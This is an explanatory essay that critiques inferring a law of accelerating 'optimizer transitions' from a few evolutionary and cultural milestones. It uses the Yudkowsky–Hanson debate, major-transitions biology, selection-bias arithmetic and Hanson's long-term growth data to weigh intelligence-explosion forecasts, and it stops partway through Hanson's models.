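# Inferring a law of accelerating optimizer transitions from a handful of cases

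## The claimed pattern and the transitions behind it

Life on Earth is roughly four billion years old, and for most of that time it consisted of single cells. Animals with brains appeared within the last billion years, humans within the last few million, and writing, science and computers within the last few thousand. Major changes look much more frequent in the later parts of this history, and many people have wondered whether the increase follows a rule.

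Some writers on the future of artificial intelligence (AI) see at least a loose pattern in a short list of events that includes the first self-copying molecules, sexual reproduction, human culture and science. They argue that these events changed how new designs come about as well as which designs existed, and that the search for better designs ran faster after each one. By their reasoning, an AI that could redesign itself would be another such event and should also bring a speedup, perhaps an enormous one. They infer a general law from about five events on a single planet, then use that law to make a forecast.

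The best-known version comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. He published it on 23 June 2008 in a blog post, "Optimization and the Singularity", during a long argument with the economist Robin Hanson about how suddenly AI might surpass people. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) reprints the post as "Optimization and the Intelligence Explosion", along with the rest of their exchange.

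### Meta level and object level

An optimization process, in Yudkowsky's sense, is anything that reliably finds rare, good designs in a large space of possible ones. His example is a car. Take a car apart, jumble the pieces at random, and the result will almost never be something that a person could travel in. Working vehicles make up a tiny share of the possible arrangements, so whatever keeps turning them out must be doing some kind of search. One can even put a number on it:

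bits of optimization = log₂ (all possible outcomes ÷ outcomes at least as good as the one reached)

A process that hits a one-in-a-million target exerts about 20 bits of optimization. Getting 40 bits by random sampling would take about a trillion samples.

The definition doesn't require a mind. In *My Naturalistic Awakening*, Yudkowsky recalls arriving at it by generalizing from human intelligence, natural selection and a plot device in his own fiction, all of which confine the future to a narrow range of outcomes. Natural selection has no mind and therefore no goals, but it produces eyes and wings. He admits that the label fits evolution and people only approximately, since neither has consistent preferences.

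Yudkowsky's argument depends on separating the process that searches for designs, which he calls the meta level, from the designs it produces, which he calls the object level. Before humans, the object level included dinosaurs, butterflies and cats, and the meta level consisted of natural selection and sexual recombination. A cat's anatomy is far more complicated than the recipe that produced it, "mutate, recombine, reproduce". Yudkowsky finds this unsurprising because the cat resulted from billions of years of search, while natural selection just happened to start one day. An optimizer transition changes how the search works, not only what it has found.

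### How the search began and how it changed

According to Yudkowsky, there was no search process for the first nine billion years after the Big Bang. A star that burned longer or brighter than its neighbours passed none of its characteristics on to other stars. The first replicator changed this. He imagines a self-copying molecule that had one chance in 10³⁰ of forming and then made ten billion copies of itself. The increase in number matters less than the copying errors. A few of the faulty copies replicated better than the original, and errors in copying those produced further, similar variants, so earlier successes now affected which variants were tried next.

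Ordinary evolution does not change this procedure. A better amoeba still evolves through the same cycle of mutation, reproduction and selection. But a few products of evolution did change it. Cell boundaries gave a set of molecules a common reproductive fate, so the benefits of their chemical activity stayed within the cell. DNA separated information storage from chemical work and carried information more accurately, so a lineage could retain more of it. Sexual recombination added a step to the cycle itself by mixing the genes of two parents, which allows helpful mutations from different lineages to end up in one body. Yudkowsky calls sex the archetypal case, and he takes the fact that biologists arrange whole histories of life around such events as a sign of how powerful and rare they are.

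Brains came much later, and on this account they mattered little for hundreds of millions of years. Beavers build dams and bees build hives, but neither worked out how, and neither can learn to build what the other builds. What a cat learns is lost when it dies, whereas human skills accumulate because people pass them on through language. *Multilevel evolutionary developmental optimization (MEDO)* (2019), a theoretical paper on preferences and selection, similarly argues that genetic selection remained dominant over nervous systems for most of evolutionary history, and that the new optimization process arrived with culture.

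*Evolving Culture vs Local Minima* (2012) suggests why passing ideas on should help so much. A lone learner easily gets stuck at a local minimum, a solution that no small adjustment improves even though better ones exist further away. Hints from other people can get the learner unstuck, so a population of brains can reach ideas that no single brain would have found by watching nature. The paper describes this process as a form of approximate optimization in its own right, which it must be for culture to count as a change in the search under Yudkowsky's scheme.

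Writing and science are the most recent changes, and Yudkowsky considers their effect on the brain shallow. They give people methods for thinking and help them remember, but they don't change the brain itself. The inventor of Bayes's theorem, the rule for revising beliefs on new evidence, could not rewire his own brain to follow it. Yudkowsky compares this history to a search that leaps from island to island, where good islands tend to lie near better ones but the jumper's legs usually stay the same. Occasionally something like sex or science changes the legs, and then, he writes, "everything proceeds faster from there."

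In this picture, progress can accelerate without any transition. Even when the meta level stays fixed, each discovery on the object level can open the way to others. Yudkowsky says so himself, and allows that the resulting progress may even be exponential. So accelerating progress does not by itself show that the optimizer has changed.

### Five cases and their dates

Yudkowsky's history consists of five cases: natural selection of replicators, cells and DNA, sexual recombination, brains with cumulative culture, and writing and science. Some are dated much better than others.

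Nobody has dated the first replicator or the first cell directly. Biologists work backwards from the last universal common ancestor, the organism from which all known cellular life descends. In *The nature of the last universal common ancestor*, Moody, Álvarez-Carretero and colleagues (2024) estimated that it lived about 4.2 billion years ago, with a range of 4.09 to 4.33 billion. They used a molecular clock, a method that converts genetic differences between living species into time using dated fossils and chemical traces in old rocks. They picked genes that had already duplicated before this ancestor lived. Every later split between species shows up twice, once in each copy of the gene, so one calibration date can fix two points on the tree. They also reconstructed the organism as a cell comparable to modern bacteria, with a genome of at least 2.5 million base pairs and around 2,600 proteins,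 living among other microbes. Replicators, cells and DNA must therefore all have appeared before this ancestor lived.

Other molecular clock studies give different dates for the common ancestor. *ATP synthase evolution on a cross-braced dated tree of life* gives a mean of 4.46 billion years and cites two recent studies with ranges of 3.42 to 4.05 and 3.93 to 4.48 billion. Much of the disagreement comes from how old each team assumes the root of the tree can be. The method can go badly wrong. In one example from *An estimate of the deepest branches of the tree of life*, an analysis of ribosomal genes alone put the common ancestor at about seven billion years, older than the Earth.

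In the 2008 debate, Hanson dated sexual recombination to 1.1 billion years ago, a figure he took from a list of dramatic events in the fossil record. The same list dates the first single-celled eukaryotes (organisms whose cells have a nucleus) to 1.8 billion years ago. Since fossils give only the latest possible date for an invention, sex among eukaryotes could have begun at any time between those two dates.

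The emergence of brains with cumulative culture is hard to assign a single date. *On the statistical mechanics of life* (2019) dates neurons to around 600 million years ago and language to 100,000 years ago. *Two Cognitive Transitions Underlying the Capacity for Cultural Evolution* (2018) describes two changes, the appearance of a culture richer than that of apes as early as 2.2 million years ago and an explosion of creative culture much later, in the Middle and Upper Paleolithic. The conventional dates for writing and science are about 5,000 and about 400 years ago, though the date for science depends on what counts as science.

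| Case | What changed in the search | Approximate date | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural selection of replicators | Search begins: faulty copies, of which the better copiers spread | More than 4.2 billion years ago | No direct date; estimates for the later common ancestor run from 3.4 to 4.5 billion |
| Cells and DNA | Molecules share a fate; information lasts longer | More than 4.2 billion years ago | As above; time since the first replicator unknown |
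| Sexual recombination | Genes from two parents mix | 1.1 billion years ago | Possibly as early as 1.8 billion |
| Brains with cumulative culture | Learned skills outlive the learner | 2.2 million to 100,000 years ago | Depends on whether early culture or language marks the start |
| Writing and science | Records and methods guide thought | 5,000 and 400 years ago | Start of science is partly a matter of definition |

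The gaps between these dates do not shrink in an orderly way. Moody and colleagues take the impact that formed the Moon, about 4.51 billion years ago, as the earliest possible limit, because it would have sterilized whatever was there. On their central date, replicators, cells and DNA all appeared within some 300 million years of the impact. Sex took at least another 2.4 billion. Even with the youngest published date for the common ancestor, the wait for sex is longer than the wait for cells. A long wait does not prove a slow search, since some inventions may be harder to find, but the dates in the first half of the timeline do not directly show acceleration.

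### The order, size and cause claims

People who cite the list may be making different claims. The most modest is the order claim, that each later era ran faster than the one before. The size claim adds that transitions multiply speed by similar factors, so one can estimate the next factor from the earlier ones. The cause claim is that changes to the meta level produce the largest speedups. One can accept the other two claims without the size claim, but only the size claim would give a numerical estimate of the next speedup.

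Testing the order claim requires a measure of speed that applies to both bacteria and laboratories. Yudkowsky prefers to measure how long a new adaptation takes to replace an old one after conditions change, rather than count organisms, because a better design can reduce the population. He imagines a new kind of wolf that hunts 20 percent better but burns 10 percent more energy. It may displace the old wolves, and the same territory may then support fewer wolves. Measuring by replacement time, he expects that sex sped up evolution, but he calls the inference from this to visibly faster progress in the fossil record "tentative, difficult, and controversial".

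The step to human culture is far easier to judge. By his account, natural selection takes millions of years to produce a complex new design, while human programmers can design a machine with a hundred interdependent parts in an afternoon. No reasonable measure would reverse that comparison. The evidence for the order claim is therefore very strong for this step but thin for the others, so it poorly supports a statement about every era.

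Testing the size claim requires the speed before and after each transition, in the same unit, for enough transitions to show whether speed rose by a similar factor each time. Five cases give at most four factors, because nothing was searching before the first replicator to provide an earlier speed for comparison. Choosing a unit is hard even for science, where records are plentiful. *Cooperative Evolutionary Pressure and Diminishing Returns Might Explain the Fermi Paradox* (2024) cites a finding that scientific output doubles every nine years, and in the same passage cites research showing diminishing, logarithmic returns. Whether science is speeding up or slowing down depends on whether one counts papers or measures what they achieve. Hanson, who did produce a numerical forecast, used economic growth and a different list of transitions that included farming and industry.

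Dates and speeds alone cannot show that changes to the meta level caused the speedups. Testing that claim requires looking for meta-level changes that brought no speedup, and for speedups that came without a meta-level change. A list of only the meta-level changes that mattered cannot include either kind of counterexample. It would also help to know the mechanism in each case, as with recombination, where we can say what the new step does to the search. Hanson doubts that the record supports the claim, particularly for farming and industry.

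### What Yudkowsky does and does not infer

Yudkowsky does not simply extrapolate a trend from five cases. He describes his own comparison as "mere analogic reasoning" that is good at best for qualitative predictions. He declines to extend a graph of biological and economic growth across the arrival of self-improving AI because he thinks it is the wrong graph. He would instead plot optimization power in against optimized product out, without time as an axis. He is willing to make predictions like "Things should speed up here," but not to predict that some doubling time should be cut in half.

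In a comment in the same debate, he goes further and says he would compare the shift to self-improving AI only to the dawn of life, and then only to convey how large an event he has in mind, not to extrapolate from it. He also does not think that a change matters in proportion to how "meta" it is. Some object-level innovations are huge, in his view, because they open up a new region of designs.

So he mainly defends a loose form of the cause claim, that changes to the optimizer itself are rare and powerful, and that an AI able to rewrite itself would make them routine. His account also includes the order claim, but not the size claim. Others draw even weaker conclusions from the history. A commenter on the LessWrong post *What Is the Singularity Summit* counts two earlier occasions on which a much better kind of optimizer appeared, and concludes that there is no particular reason to rule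 out another. Two cases are enough for that conclusion, since even one shows that such a change is possible.

### What the list is for

The list matters because it bears on a dispute about an intelligence explosion. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky credits I. J. Good with the idea that a sufficiently advanced machine could build a smarter version of itself, which could build a still smarter one, until the result vastly exceeded human intelligence. Takeoff usually means the passage from roughly human-level AI to AI far beyond it. People describe a takeoff by its speed, since it might take days or decades.

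Yudkowsky uses a bond to explain what is special about the AI case. If the bond pays ten dollars a year and the owner spends the money, total receipts grow linearly, *y* = *mt*. If the owner buys more bonds with each payment, the rate of growth depends on what has already accumulated, d*y*/d*t* = *my*, and the total grows exponentially. Until now the products of optimization have rarely fed back into the optimizer, but in a self-improving AI they would do so constantly. He does not believe that equations this simple describe a real AI, and he accepts that feedback can also stop producing gains. For example, an optimizing compiler, a program that makes other programs run faster, can rewrite itself to run faster once and then never improve again.

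A forecast can take the outside view, which relies on the record of similar cases, or the inside view, which relies on the workings of the case at hand. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) contains an example of the inside view that starts from research effort. In its naive model, a roughly thousandfold increase in AI research effort produces more than a century of technological progress within a decade, a speedup of at least ten times. This estimate does not depend on earlier transitions such as the appearance of replicators or sex.

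The outside view needs a reference class, a set of past cases to which the new one belongs. Past changes to the optimizer are the only completed precedents for AI that redesigns itself. Yudkowsky thinks the outside view works well for problems drawn from "a barrel of causally similar problems" but fails when the underlying causes change, because people then argue about which cases are similar. For those situations he recommends what he calls the weak inside view, which means picturing the causes and drawing only rough conclusions where the evidence strongly favors one side. Hanson replies that the past is still informative if described in the right terms, which economists already have.

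Neither position settles how much the list should change an unsure forecaster's mind. That depends on the likelihood ratio, which is how much more probable the evidence is under one hypothesis than under another. Suppose people looking back over history would produce a list like Yudkowsky's nine times in ten if there were a law of acceleration, and six times in ten if there were not. The ratio is then 1.5, and a forecaster who began at even odds should move to three to two in favor of the law. If the chance of such a list without a law were only one in a hundred, the ratio would be 90. The ratios differ only because the calculations make different assumptions about how easily someone could have assembled the same five cases without a law.

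## Choosing the cases after the fact

Yudkowsky chose his five cases knowing how four billion years of history had turned out, as did everyone who has since repeated or amended the list. This does no harm if the reason for picking an event is unrelated to the speedup it is supposed to illustrate. If the two are related, it is easy to compile a list of accelerations whether or not there is a law behind them, and the likelihood ratio in favor of the law falls towards one.

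### Listing events for their consequences

Suppose a historian lists an event only if the pace of change rose after it. Every event on the list will then be followed by a rise, even if something else caused both the events and the rises, or if the pace rose at random moments and the historian picked a notable event from shortly before each one. The list is no evidence that such events speed up change, because the historian would have left out any event that wasn't followed by a rise.

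Yudkowsky's definition avoids this problem, because a biologist can establish that sex changed the search without knowing what happened to the pace of evolution afterwards. The problem arises when he selects cases for his list. Many changes might satisfy the definition, but he names only a few, pointing out that biologists organize whole histories of life around them. Biologists choose those events because they had large consequences, so someone working from their histories would be unlikely to hear of a change to the search that made little difference.

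Biologists have argued about the same mistake. Herron (2021), in *What are the major transitions?*, rejects importance as a criterion for grouping evolutionary events because importance is an outcome. Researchers can measure it by the size of the change in the organism, the effects on other species or the number of new species that follow, and they are unlikely to agree on which to use. The more serious problem is that the criterion makes some questions meaningless. If an event must lead to a large burst of new species to qualify, nobody can use the qualifying events to find out what causes such bursts. Herron compares this to requiring that a planet have a biosphere, which would make it meaningless to ask which kinds of planets can support life. The same objection applies to the cause claim, with speedups in place of bursts of new species.

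### The biologists' major transitions

There is a famous list in biology to compare with Yudkowsky's. In *The Major Transitions in Evolution* (1995), John Maynard Smith and Eörs Szathmáry described eight changes:

1. replicating molecules came together in compartments;
2. independent replicators joined into chromosomes;
3. DNA and protein took over from RNA;
4. eukaryotic cells arose from prokaryotes, the simpler cells without a nucleus;
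5. sexual populations arose from asexual ones;
6. single cells gave rise to multicellular life;
7. solitary individuals formed colonies;
8. primate societies became human societies, with language.

They were trying to explain how life became more complex. AI had no part in it, which makes their list a useful check.

The eight transitions involve two ideas, a change in how organisms store and pass on information, and a merger after which things that used to reproduce on their own can do so only as parts of a larger whole. The change in information is close to what Yudkowsky means by the meta level. *Transitions in cognitive evolution*, which applies the scheme to minds, describes the 1995 list in this way, as a few changes in inheritance and organization that altered what later lineages could evolve. Mergers have no real counterpart in Yudkowsky's account, since a new kind of individual, such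 as an ant colony, isn't obviously a new way of searching for designs.

Herron compared eight versions of the framework, starting with one from 1974 and ending with his own. The table lists his counts beside the five cases, though some of the matches are rough.

| Event | Among Yudkowsky's five cases? | Versions that include it, out of eight |
|---|---|---|
| Eukaryotic cells | No | 8 |
| Multicellular organisms | No | 8 |
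| Eusocial colonies, such as those of ants | No | 8 |
| Protocells or the origin of life | Yes | 7 |
| Chromosomes | Partly, under cells and DNA | 6 |
| Sex | Yes | 3 |
| Language or memes | Yes, as cumulative culture | 3 |
| Genetic code | Partly, under cells and DNA | 2 |
| Writing and science | Yes | 0 |

Yudkowsky leaves out the three events on which all eight versions agree. Each of his cases after the origin of life appears in a minority of the versions or in none. Other biologists' lists also differ. *Early evolution without a tree of life* puts the 1995 list next to Nick Lane's ten great inventions of evolution and Eugene Koonin's six transitions. Lane's list includes photosynthesis, sight, warm blood and death, and Koonin's includes viruses and the animal phyla. The eukaryotic cell is the only item that clearly appears on all three.

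Yudkowsky can fairly reply that he was asking a different question, and that by his definition a multicellular body belongs on the object level because it is mostly something evolution found. But if his category is not the biologists' category, then the prominence of major transitions in biology is little evidence of how powerful his kind of event is.

Biologists also disagree about whether the events on their own list belong together. McShea and Simpson (2011), in *The miscellaneous transitions in evolution*, open with Mark Twain's joke that if the Eiffel Tower stood for the age of the world, humanity's share would be the skin of paint on the topmost knob, and anybody would see that the tower was built for the paint. They then ask what single quantity, if any, rises through the transitions that lead to people. They wanted a "theoretical unity" of this kind but did not find it in the 1995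 list, which they thought mixed unlike events. In a passage that Herron quotes, they call the framework "philosophically muddled and scientifically casual".

Their question applies to Yudkowsky's list too. He groups these events because he thinks each one changed the search, but they also all lie on the path to human scientists, and that could be the real reason they are on the list. Herron notes that most major transitions did not lead to humans. None of the origins of eusocial colonies did, and neither did most origins of multicellularity. He suggests that if we ranked living things by the number of levels nested inside one another, a grove of quaking aspens or a supercolony of ants might rank highest.

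Two repairs followed. Szathmáry (2015), in *Toward major evolutionary transitions theory 2.0*, kept both ideas and called the double approach "a feature rather than a bug". He stopped counting chromosomes and sex as separate transitions and added plastids, the compartments where plants photosynthesize, leaving seven transitions. He conceded that anyone can define a list arbitrarily, but said that what matters is how its items belong together.

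Other biologists kept only the idea about mergers. Herron would exclude the genetic code and language. The philosopher of biology Samir Okasha would also exclude changes in how organisms store or transmit information. He reports the worry that the label now covers any event an author considers important enough. *The Evolution of Complex Multicellularity in Land Plants* describes the merger criterion as a leading approach and notes that it excludes both sex and language. Even human society may not qualify as a merger. McShea (2023), in *Four reasons for scepticism about a human major transition in social individuality*, observes that when a higher-level individual forms, natural selection tends to strip parts from its members, as it has in other transitions, but that humans show little sign of this.

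Much of the field has moved away from the half of the 1995 scheme that resembled Yudkowsky's, so he can't take an existing list of changes to the meta level from the field. This doesn't refute him, because these biologists want a category that helps them study how new individuals arise.

Szathmáry's reasons for demoting sex do affect one of the five cases. He thinks eukaryotic sex arose together with the eukaryotic cell, perhaps as part of the same process. He calls the divide between prokaryotes and eukaryotes "the biggest known evolutionary discontinuity" and reports an emerging consensus that it stems from eukaryotes acquiring mitochondria, which supply a cell with energy. With more energy per gene, eukaryotes could experiment with more genes. If sex and mitochondria arrived at about the same time, any speedup that followed may have been due to a better energy supply, which is an object-level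 improvement.

The date is also questionable. Bacteria exchange genes too, and Szathmáry argues that the genetic code could not have grown to its present form in reasonable time unless early cells had also exchanged genes. All known cellular life shares that code. So if the change that matters is the mixing of genes from different lineages, it had already happened by the last universal common ancestor, more than two billion years before the date Hanson used for sex. Yudkowsky's archetypal case may therefore be the wrong event, or it may be misdated.

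### Changes to the search that led nowhere

Testing the causal claim requires counting all changes to the search, including those after which little happened, but a list of successes leaves those out.

A made-up example shows how much the method of selection matters. Suppose that 95 percent of meta-level changes speed up the search if the law holds, and only half do if it doesn't. Someone who draws five changes at random and finds a speedup after every one has strong evidence for the law, because that result has a 77 percent chance with the law (0.95⁵) and a 3 percent chance without it (0.5⁵), a likelihood ratio of about 25. If the same person instead searches through a hundred changes and writes down the five most impressive speedups, the list looks the same, but the ratio is close to one because there would almost certainly be at least five speedups with or without the law.

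Szathmáry comes closest to listing the missing cases. His revised table has a column for "limited transitions", which share the usual features of the major ones but did not lead to a vast spread of new forms. They include animal culture and the 21st and 22nd amino acids, which some organisms have added to the standard twenty. By Yudkowsky's standard these look like changes to the meta level, because a new amino acid adds a building block for proteins and animal culture lets a learned skill outlive the learner. Szathmáry regards such cases as transitions still "in bud" and allows that some may develop fully over the coming billions of years. For now, they should be included in the total when counting how often a meta-level change leads to acceleration.

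Inventions that arose repeatedly are especially helpful because they let us calculate how often they succeeded. According to Szathmáry, multicellularity arose more than 20 times but took "spectacular" forms only in plants, animals and fungi. On these figures, it succeeded less than 15 percent of the time, but someone who listed only the three successes would conclude that it always does. Multicellularity is a doubtful example of a meta-level change, although Szathmáry connects it with new ways for cells to inherit information. Nobody has a comparable count for the clear examples.

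Some changes to the search may even have slowed it. Szathmáry argues that gene exchange was probably harmful before chromosomes evolved, because it let parasitic genes spread from one primitive cell to another. That weakened selection between cells, which kept cooperative sets of genes together. Gene exchange later became indispensable to bacteria. So the effect of a meta-level change can depend on when it comes, and recombination may have no single typical effect.

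Octopuses, squid and cuttlefish are a living candidate. To make a protein, a cell first copies a gene into RNA, and enzymes can edit the copy before the cell uses it. Humans do this with only a handful of their roughly 20,000 genes. *The Current State of Cephalopod Science* reports that in these animals more than half of the RNA copies that cells turn into protein carry edits, and that 65 percent of the edits change the protein. This editing appears to slow the evolution of their DNA. The enzymes recognize the stretches on either side of an editing site, so mutations there would disrupt the editing, and selection removes them. Rosenthal, a biologist at the Marine Biological Laboratory in Massachusetts, describes mutation as the usual currency of natural selection and says that these animals suppress it to keep their flexibility. The new way of producing variety thus seems to have slowed the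 old one. Nobody knows whether their evolution slowed overall, because nobody has a measure that combines the two.

The longest stall may be the Acheulean, a prehistoric tradition of stone tools, best known for its handaxes, that lasted from about 1.7 million to 0.3 million years ago. Archaeologists have long found it strange that toolmakers innovated so little in that time. According to *The Victoria West*, a study of early toolmaking in South Africa, this was part of what the archaeologist Glynn Isaac called a "great puzzle". *Modeling Effects of Local Extinctions on Culture Change and Diversity* (2010) describes the same or similar tools recurring at different times and places, with truly new techniques appearing very rarely. *Random walks in handaxe knapping before 1.2 million years ago*, a 2026 study of Ethiopian sites, found plenty of variation over short periods but no sign of progressive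 improvement.

Some change did occur during the stall. *The Victoria West* also cites evidence of stone blades from about half a million years ago, and *The earliest elephant-bone tool from Europe* describes two fairly stable periods with a "step change" between them. Traditions could also vanish. *Regional extinction(s) but continental persistence in European Acheulean culture* (Key, 2024) found repeated cycles of loss in northern Europe, but a continuous record for southern Europe as a whole.

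The Acheulean counts against the cause claim only if its makers learned from one another. Most archaeologists think they did, but *The acheulean handaxe* questions whether culture alone explains why the key features of handaxes stayed the same for some 1.5 million years. If genes were partly responsible, the long stall is weaker evidence about culture.

The Acheulean also shows how dating a transition can become circular. If cumulative culture began 2.2 million years ago, the earliest published date, more than a million years of near standstill followed. If it began 100,000 years ago, the latest published date, the speedup came soon after. A forecaster who prefers the late date because progress sped up then is using the acceleration to date its own cause. Independent evidence, such as evidence about language, may support the late date, but it would have to persuade someone who didn't know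 when the speedup happened.

Even a careful census would miss changes that wiped out every lineage that adopted them, because it could draw only on surviving lineages and on traces left by extinct ones.

### The reference class problem

The choice of cases also decides what a forecaster compares AI with. Philosophers have discussed this difficulty since the nineteenth century under the name of the reference class problem. Roth and Tolbert (2025), in *Resolving the Reference Class Problem at Scale*, give a definition adapted from one by the philosopher Alan Hájek (2007). The problem arises for a case *e* and a possible outcome *F* when *e* belongs to two classes, S₁ and S₂, neither of which contains the other, and

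Pr(*F* | S₁) ≠ Pr(*F* | S₂)

Each class then gives its own probability for the same event, and the data don't determine which one to use.

In their example, only 10 of the 1,000 spectators at a rodeo paid. Ten of the spectators are former Boy Scouts, nine of whom paid, and three are Canadians, two of whom paid. The chance that Alfred, a Canadian former Boy Scout, sneaked in is 99 percent based on the whole crowd, 33 percent based on the Canadians, and 10 percent based on the Scouts. The narrowest class, Canadian former Boy Scouts, doesn't help because Alfred is the only one there. A narrow class has too few members to give a frequency, and there are many ways to choose a wider one.

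Like Alfred, self-improving AI belongs to several classes. It would be a change to the optimizer, like sex or culture; an economic transition, like farming or industry; and software that rewrites software, like Yudkowsky's optimizing compiler. The first class suggests a new era, while the last suggests a single modest gain. The best-fitting class would be AI systems that have already gone through a takeoff, but there are none.

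Roth and Tolbert are more hopeful about forecasts that people make in large numbers. Suppose two models of hospital readmission disagree about many patients. The hospital can wait to see which of those patients come back and use the results to correct at least one model. So two models can't keep disagreeing widely and stay equally well supported. The method depends on having many outcomes to check, so it can't help much with an event that has not happened yet and may happen only once.

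A commenter challenged Hanson's choice of cases in 2008. Hanson had used earlier transitions, including farming and industry, to argue that the next one would bring only moderate inequality and that an AI in somebody's basement was unlikely to take over the world. The commenter agreed that looking at past developments was a good idea but thought these were the wrong ones. The commenter thought the relevant class was "genetic takeovers", in which one carrier of hereditary information displaces another. The chemist A. G. Cairns-Smith coined the term for his theory that life began with clay minerals and that genes like ours replaced them later. The roboticist Hans Moravec extended the idea to machines that would carry on human culture without human genes. The commenter wrote that trying to learn about AI from farming and industry was like predicting the properties of neutron stars by looking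 at gold and lead.

Hanson found the category hard to understand, since the commenter was using "genetic" as a metaphor and nearly every innovation is an idea that spreads. He also argued that a good analyst collects as much relevant data as possible, rather than choosing the right data at the start, and then uses statistical inference to find out which of it can be ignored without changing the results much. He said it would be more useful to tell him what he had left out than what to throw away. The commenter denied having asked him to throw anything out, and said only that there was more evidence to consider than the recent economic successes of our ancestors.

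Hanson's rule is a good defence against people who drop the cases that don't suit them, but it is hard to follow here. When there are many more cases than variables, statistics can show that a variable is irrelevant. With five cases that differ in a dozen ways (date, kind of inheritance, energy supply, population size and so on), countless explanations fit perfectly, so somebody still has to judge which differences are relevant. The shortage of cases is even worse for the commenter's class, since the takeover from clay is a conjecture and the one from genes to machines has not happened. Another participant in the thread complained about Hanson's own comparison that "by throwing away enough information you can half-prove anything".

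### Acceleration from evenly spaced events

Suppose five events are separated by four gaps of different lengths, and the gaps come in random order. There are 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 24 possible orders, and in only one is each gap shorter than the one before. The chance of steady acceleration is therefore 1 in 24, or about 4 percent. Many researchers call a result significant if it would turn up by chance less than 5 percent of the time, so five accelerating events would appear significant.

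That figure assumes that the five events were the only candidates. In a history with no acceleration, eleven equally notable events, numbered 1 to 11, might occur at equal intervals. A writer who chooses events 1, 5, 8, 10 and 11 gets gaps of 4, 3, 2 and 1, so history appears to accelerate steadily. Choosing events 1, 2, 4, 7 and 11 instead would make it appear to slow down.

Eleven evenly spaced events contain 462 possible lists of five, exactly one of which accelerates. Twenty evenly spaced events contain 233 accelerating lists of five, and some published lists have 14 to 28 milestones to pick from. A writer can arrive at an accelerating list in good faith if some events seem more striking partly because of where they fall in the story. Trying several lists has a similar effect, even when the gaps are random. With 17 unrelated lists of five, the chance that at least one accelerates all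 the way is better than even.

The real cases allow some of the same freedom. Yudkowsky's history treats replicators and cells as separate events, and its gaps do not shrink throughout, because the wait for sex was longer than the wait for cells. But someone could reasonably treat replicators and cells as a single event, the origin of life, and separate writing from science. That again makes five events: life, sex, culture, writing and science. The gaps are now roughly 3.1 billion years, 1.1 billion years, 2.2 million years and 4,600 years, each shorter than the last. Two defensible decisions about how to divide the same history have turned a failed test into a result that appears significant at the 4 percent level.

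Human designers plainly work faster than natural selection, however the list is grouped, so the eleven events don't undermine the claim that acceleration is real. But given the arithmetic, seeing the gaps shrink several times in a row is no reason for extra confidence.

### Fixing the rules beforehand

The most direct protection is to write down a rule for inclusion before looking at what happened next. Herron proposes such a rule for biology. He would count only events that produced a new population of evolutionary individuals, meaning units on which natural selection can act, and he would count all of them, whether or not anything important followed. His rule brings in neglected cases such as colonial corals and the amoeba *Paulinella*, which took in a photosynthetic bacterium fairly recently. Herron says that this gives researchers more cases to study, and a census of the known cases instead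 of a biased sample.

A similar rule for optimizer transitions might count every lasting change in how a lineage or society produces, combines or preserves new variants. The list would then include octopus RNA editing, extra amino acids and animal cultures as well as sex and science. One group of researchers could apply the rule without any information about pace, while another estimated the pace without knowing which events had qualified. Because everybody knows the outline of human history, the rule would be more convincing if researchers tested it on other branches of life, where nobody has a favored account to defend.

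An easier check is to use lists that people made for other purposes. *Early evolution without a tree of life* notes that half of the eight transitions on the 1995 list belong to early evolution, ending with the eukaryotic cell, whose oldest fossils in Hanson's source are 1.8 billion years old. Counting from the impact that formed the Moon, the first four transitions took up to 2.7 billion years and the other four fit into the last 1.8 billion, so their frequency increased slightly. If sex arose together with the eukaryotic cell, as Szathmáry believes, the split is five and three, and the frequency decreased slightly instead. This count is too crude to detect bunching near the present, and it measures how often transitions came, not how fast the search ran between them. Still, someone who had only this list would have little reason to propose a law. Such lists aren't wholly independent either,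 because the people who make them share an interest in large consequences and in human ancestry.

Forecasters can also repeat the analysis with each case left out in turn. For Yudkowsky's five cases, with writing standing for the last, the gaps shrink steadily if one omits either replicators or cells, but not if one omits sex, culture or writing. The result therefore depends on how one treats the first few hundred million years of life, the most poorly dated part of the record. In the regrouped list, which runs from life to science, the gaps keep shrinking whichever event is omitted. But the pattern fails if one adds the eukaryotic cell at 1.8 billion years and keeps sex at 1.1 billion, because the 700 million years between them are fewer than the 1.1 billion that passed before culture. Forecasters should therefore also test the effect of adding cases, which leaving cases out can't reveal.

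## Estimating the next speedup from three past ones

The fullest attempt to support the size claim is Hanson's *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (1998, revised 2000). Hanson measured speed by the growth of the world economy and divided its history into growth modes, long eras in which output doubles at a steady interval. He reasoned that if each mode grew faster than the last by a similar factor, one could estimate how fast the next would grow.

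Hanson fitted curves to a series of output figures, so a transition is the date at which one curve overtakes another. That left him less freedom than someone compiling a list of great events, although he still had to decide how many curves to use and how to combine them.

### Two million years of output

The series has 54 points, from two million BC to the end of the twentieth century. Nobody recorded the world's output for most of that time, but the economic historian Brad De Long had estimated it back to one million BC, mainly from population. He combined the economist Michael Kremer's long-run population estimates with Angus Maddison's figures for output per person in the nineteenth and twentieth centuries (What We Owe the Future, *How have global population and GDP per capita changed over human history*, 2023).

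In the modern figures, output per person was higher when population was growing faster, and De Long used that relation to estimate earlier incomes. Roodman (2020), in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, doubts this method because the relation comes from a period when incomes were rising above subsistence, and De Long applied it to thousands of years when they mostly were not. De Long also added fourfold growth between 1800 and 2000 as a rough allowance for better and more varied goods. Roodman points out that goods improved before 1800 too, so some of the industrial speedup in the series results from De Long's assumption.

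The oldest population figures are the weakest. Hanson replaced De Long's numbers for dates before 10,000 BC, which he called forty-year-old speculations, with two newer estimates: about 10,000 people around two million BC and half a million around 750,000 BC. Roodman objects to both. The first comes from genetic evidence about how many people alive then were ancestors of people today, which could be far fewer than the total. The second appears to contain an arithmetical error, because the inhabited area and population density in the original 1984 calculation multiply to 9.65 million people. That is more than double the roughly four million Hanson gives for the start of farming, so it would mean the population shrank during an era when it was supposed to be growing steadily.

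The older speculations give a similar average growth rate. They put the population at 125,000 in one million BC and 3.34 million in 25,000 BC, or one doubling every 206,000 years, compared with Hanson's 224,000 to 230,000. The average may be about right, but there is very little evidence that growth was steady.

### Two ways of combining the modes

Hanson's first model adds the modes together:

output = c₁ · 2^(t/T₁) + c₂ · 2^(t/T₂) + …

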